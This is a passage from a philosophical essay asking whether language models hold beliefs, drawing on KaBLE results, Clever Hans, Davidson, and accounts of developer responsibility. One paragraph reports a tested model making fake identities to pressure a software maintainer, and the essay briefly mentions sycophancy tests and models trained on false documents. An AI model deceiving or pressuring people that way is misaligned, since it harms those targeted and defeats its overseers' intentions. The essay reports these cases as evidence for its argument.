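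Of the 41 models, 14 reliably shifted towards the right answer depending on whether John had seen the move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better. These were open models with at most a few tens of billions of weights, so their scores probably understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

Trott and colleagues also found that people, like the models, were more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage said "John thinks" than when it said where John looks. The effect was no larger in people than in the models, so patterns in language could explain it. Those patterns could not fully explain why people were more sensitive than the models to what John had seen. This fits the idea that familiarity with how the word "thinks" is used accounts for some of what looks like an understanding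 of belief, in people as well as in models.

### What KaBLE shows

Suzgun and colleagues found that models often failed to confirm that a user held a false belief the user had just stated, which seems at first to show that the models lacked the concept of belief. Their test, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), has 13,000 questions built from 500 true sentences and 500 false ones. GPT-4 confirmed users' false beliefs only 22% of the time.

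Three-year-olds also answer questions about belief as if they were questions about the facts. They do this whoever holds the belief, whereas the models did it mainly when the user held it. When the prompt said that James or Mary held the false belief, GPT-4 got about three-quarters of the questions right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got over 97% right, compared with 69% when the user held it. Claude could confirm that somebody else believed that China lends dragons to zoos, but it told a user who claimed to believe this that nobody really could.

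The later, published version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For third parties' beliefs, the drop was 1.6%, compared with 15.5% among older models.

A system that could not separate belief from fact should have failed with Mary too. More likely, developers had trained these models to correct errors, and the models corrected the user instead of answering the question. Suzgun and colleagues suggest something similar. This is a real fault in a chatbot talking to a patient with delusions, but the fault is in how the model treats users and is not a sign that it lacks the concept of belief.

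The good results with James and Mary are not strong evidence that the models have the concept, though, because the prompt contains the answer and a program could find it by matching words. When Suzgun and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, such as that Mary does not share James's belief, accuracy on false beliefs rose by nearly 12 points on average, excluding one model that did badly. They suggest that repeating the word "believe" made it clearer what the question was about, but a person who understood the question wouldn't need this help.

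Another part of KaBLE is relevant to whether models understand that only truths can be known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told that James knows that Mary knows something, then asked whether that thing was true. It said yes for only 35.8% of the true sentences. The model may have a poor grasp of the concept of knowledge, or it may be reluctant to accept the prompt's claim about what James knows, which is a sensible habit in a chatbot.

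So KaBLE's results do not show whether the models tested could have beliefs, even if Davidson's condition is right. Nor could failing such a test show that a model cannot have beliefs, if three-year-olds have them.

### The objection that developers are responsible

One could accept all this about dogs and children and still think that models are different, because a company chooses what text a model learns from and which of its answers are rewarded. The company could have chosen differently, and it is responsible for the result. Nobody has that kind of control over an ant or responsibility for it, and even parents have far less control over a child. On this view, comparing models with animals and infants leaves out the developers' role.

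This is partly right, but it combines several claims. It might mean that a trained system's behaviour is poor evidence of belief, that the system's purposes belong to its maker, or that its maker should take the blame for its errors. Each of these could be true without the others, and only some are relevant to whether the model believes what it says.

### Trained to sound like a believer

A system trained on human conversation and rewarded for answers people liked would sound as if it had beliefs whether or not it had any, so how it talks is poor evidence of whether it has them.

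Some invented numbers show how poor. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a chatbot has beliefs. If it has them, there is a 99% chance that it will sound as if it does. If it has none, its training still gives it a 95% chance of sounding that way. After talking to it, we should raise our estimate only to

0.3 × 0.99 / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.31

If we found a behaviour that had a 90% chance of occurring in a system with beliefs and a 10% chance in one without, the same calculation would raise the probability that the system has beliefs from 30% to 79%. A dog's scratching at the oak is more like this, since nobody trained the dog to behave as if it had beliefs about cats.

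Davidson had a related complaint about Alan Turing's proposal to judge from a computer's typed answers whether it can think. He thought interpreters cannot find out whether the answers mean anything unless they can observe what in the shared world the computer is responding to, and typed answers alone do not show this.

Emily Bender and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model's text cannot come from any intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. If that were right, no amount of good conversation could count as evidence of understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may well learn to represent what people think and want, especially in later training, when it is rewarded according to an estimate of what people prefer. They do not show that this happens, but Bender and colleagues would need to rule it out.

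The weaker claim, that talk is poor evidence, seems correct. It is a reason to look for other evidence, as people learned to do with trained animals. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People leaned forward slightly as they waited and relaxed when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

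Hans the horse did not know any arithmetic, but he had learned something about people's movements that they had not noticed. Pfungst discovered this by testing Hans in situations where knowing arithmetic and reading people's movements would lead to different answers. Nobody concluded from his results that horses know nothing.

*Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, a position paper, recommends that people who test language models borrow methods from the study of animals. Ying and colleagues' sycophancy experiments are close to a Clever Hans test, since a supposed expert tells the model which answer would be welcome, and the researchers check whether the model switches. Other research also relies on more than how a model talks about its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder use one kind of decision by a model to predict another, and models trained on false documents about baking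 put the wrong temperature into oven software.

Tricks are harder to rule out in a language model than in Hans the horse, who had only one. A model has learned from a large share of what people have written, including many descriptions of people acting on their beliefs, so almost any test will resemble something in that text. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has said how new a task must be before earlier exposure stops explaining success, and that people also do better on familiar kinds of problem. This is a good reason to prefer tests whose answers nobody had written down, such as the puzzle about the NSA's seeds.

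### Whose purposes does a model serve?

Goddu and colleagues come closest to the claim about purposes. They say that people construct models to serve human interests and values, and they call ChatGPT "a pretend subject engineered by real subjects". People and other animals, by contrast, learn by making changes that they themselves need and want. This would matter to an interpretationist, who holds that beliefs explain a system's behavior only together with its goals. If a model has no goals, it is hard to see what its beliefs would explain.

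An aim can come from somebody else and still belong to the creature that has it. Shepherds bred collies to like rounding up sheep because this was useful to the shepherds, but a collie today still wants to herd, and may try to herd children if there are no sheep. Parents also shape what their children care about, sometimes deliberately. The urge to mate that the orchid exploits is the wasp's own, even though it came from natural selection.

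A better version of the claim would be that only something that can fare well or badly can have aims of its own. An animal that gets things wrong may starve, while a model that gets a registration deadline wrong loses nothing. If that is right, models have no aims of their own, but the reason has nothing to do with developers. It would apply equally to a chatbot that came into existence by accident, and it would not apply to the collie, even though people did, in a sense, design it.

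Models also may not always pursue their makers' purposes. Claude Mythos 5 made fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, which neither Anthropic nor the institute running the test wanted. The model chose a series of steps that all served the same end, which a car's brakes do not do when they fail. So although one could call its behavior a malfunction, there is some reason to say that it had an aim at that moment, even if the aim came from its training and instructions.

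In "Rational Animals", Davidson mentions the question of whether only their origin prevents computers from being rational, but sets it aside. In a later paper, he imagines that lightning turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him, the Swampman. He holds that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned its words in contact with the things they stand for. If origins matter in this way, a bare model trained only on text may also lack thoughts. But that would be because of what it learned from, not because somebody planned its training, since schoolteachers also plan what children learn.

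### Who answers for a falsehood?

We don't blame an infant who says something false, but when a chatbot gives a voter the wrong deadline, it seems reasonable to blame its developers, who could have trained it differently.

Evans and colleagues think there must be new rules about who is *indirectly* responsible for what an AI system says. They explain that companies lie less than they might because an employee who lies may be personally liable, and we cannot hold an AI system to account in the same way. They add that the stakes are higher than with one dishonest employee, because a single system could tell millions of people lies tailored to each of them.

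They distinguish the developer of a system from its principal, whose goals the system is supposed to serve, and from the user who talks to it. In the sun hat example, the principal is the shop. If the developer trained the chatbot to make sales regardless of the facts, the developer could have prevented the falsehood. If the chatbot was careful with facts but the shop gave it a product sheet full of exaggerations, the shop could have prevented it. They also propose separate bodies to certify that systems are robustly truthful and to judge statements that somebody challenges. Certifiers would presumably look mostly at the developer's work, while a dispute about one statement might depend on what the shop told the chatbot to say.

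Holding a developer responsible for what a chatbot said about the hat doesn't require deciding whether the chatbot believed it, and doesn't show whether it did. If a guide dog leads its owner into traffic because of bad training, its trainers may have to answer for that, even though the dog knows the route to the station. Employers are often liable for what their employees, who certainly have beliefs, tell customers, and the builder of a bridge is responsible if it collapses, even though bridges have no beliefs.

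The following table applies the three parts of the objection to some examples.

| | Would it talk this way without the belief? | Evidence apart from talk | Where its aims come from | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parrot that says "It's raining" | Yes, if it has only copied the sound | None, if it says so in all weathers | Natural selection, and perhaps its owner's attention | Hardly anyone |
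| A toddler who says the ball is under the bed | Probably not | She looks under the bed | Natural selection and upbringing | Nobody, or her parents if it does harm |
| A guide dog on the way to the station | It doesn't talk | It finds a way round roadworks | Breeding and training | The people who trained it, or its handler |
| A chatbot that gives a registration deadline | Quite possibly | It uses the same date when it plans the voter's week | Training and instructions, if it has aims at all | The developer or the organisation that uses it |

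A parrot and a chatbot look alike if we judge them only by what they say. They differ in what else they do with the information, and we would have to examine that to decide whether either has a belief. Who is responsible for a mistake doesn't help us decide, since someone is responsible for a guide dog's mistakes and hardly anyone for a parrot's, although the dog is a much better candidate for knowing something.

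The objection does succeed against one use of the comparison, where a company might say that its chatbot is like a small child who doesn't know any better and ask us to be as forgiving. We forgive the child because she could not have done better and nobody could reasonably have taught her sooner. But a developer usually has time to test a system before releasing it, and can delay the release if the system does badly. This is one reason the standard against negligent falsehoods does not depend on how capable the particular system is.

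For the same reason, a developer gains nothing by saying that its model sincerely believed the falsehood. Parents who teach their daughter that a poisonous berry is safe are responsible if she gives one to a friend, precisely because she believed them. If a charge of fraud depends on what somebody knew or intended, a court can use the company's emails to determine what the people there knew when they trained the model.
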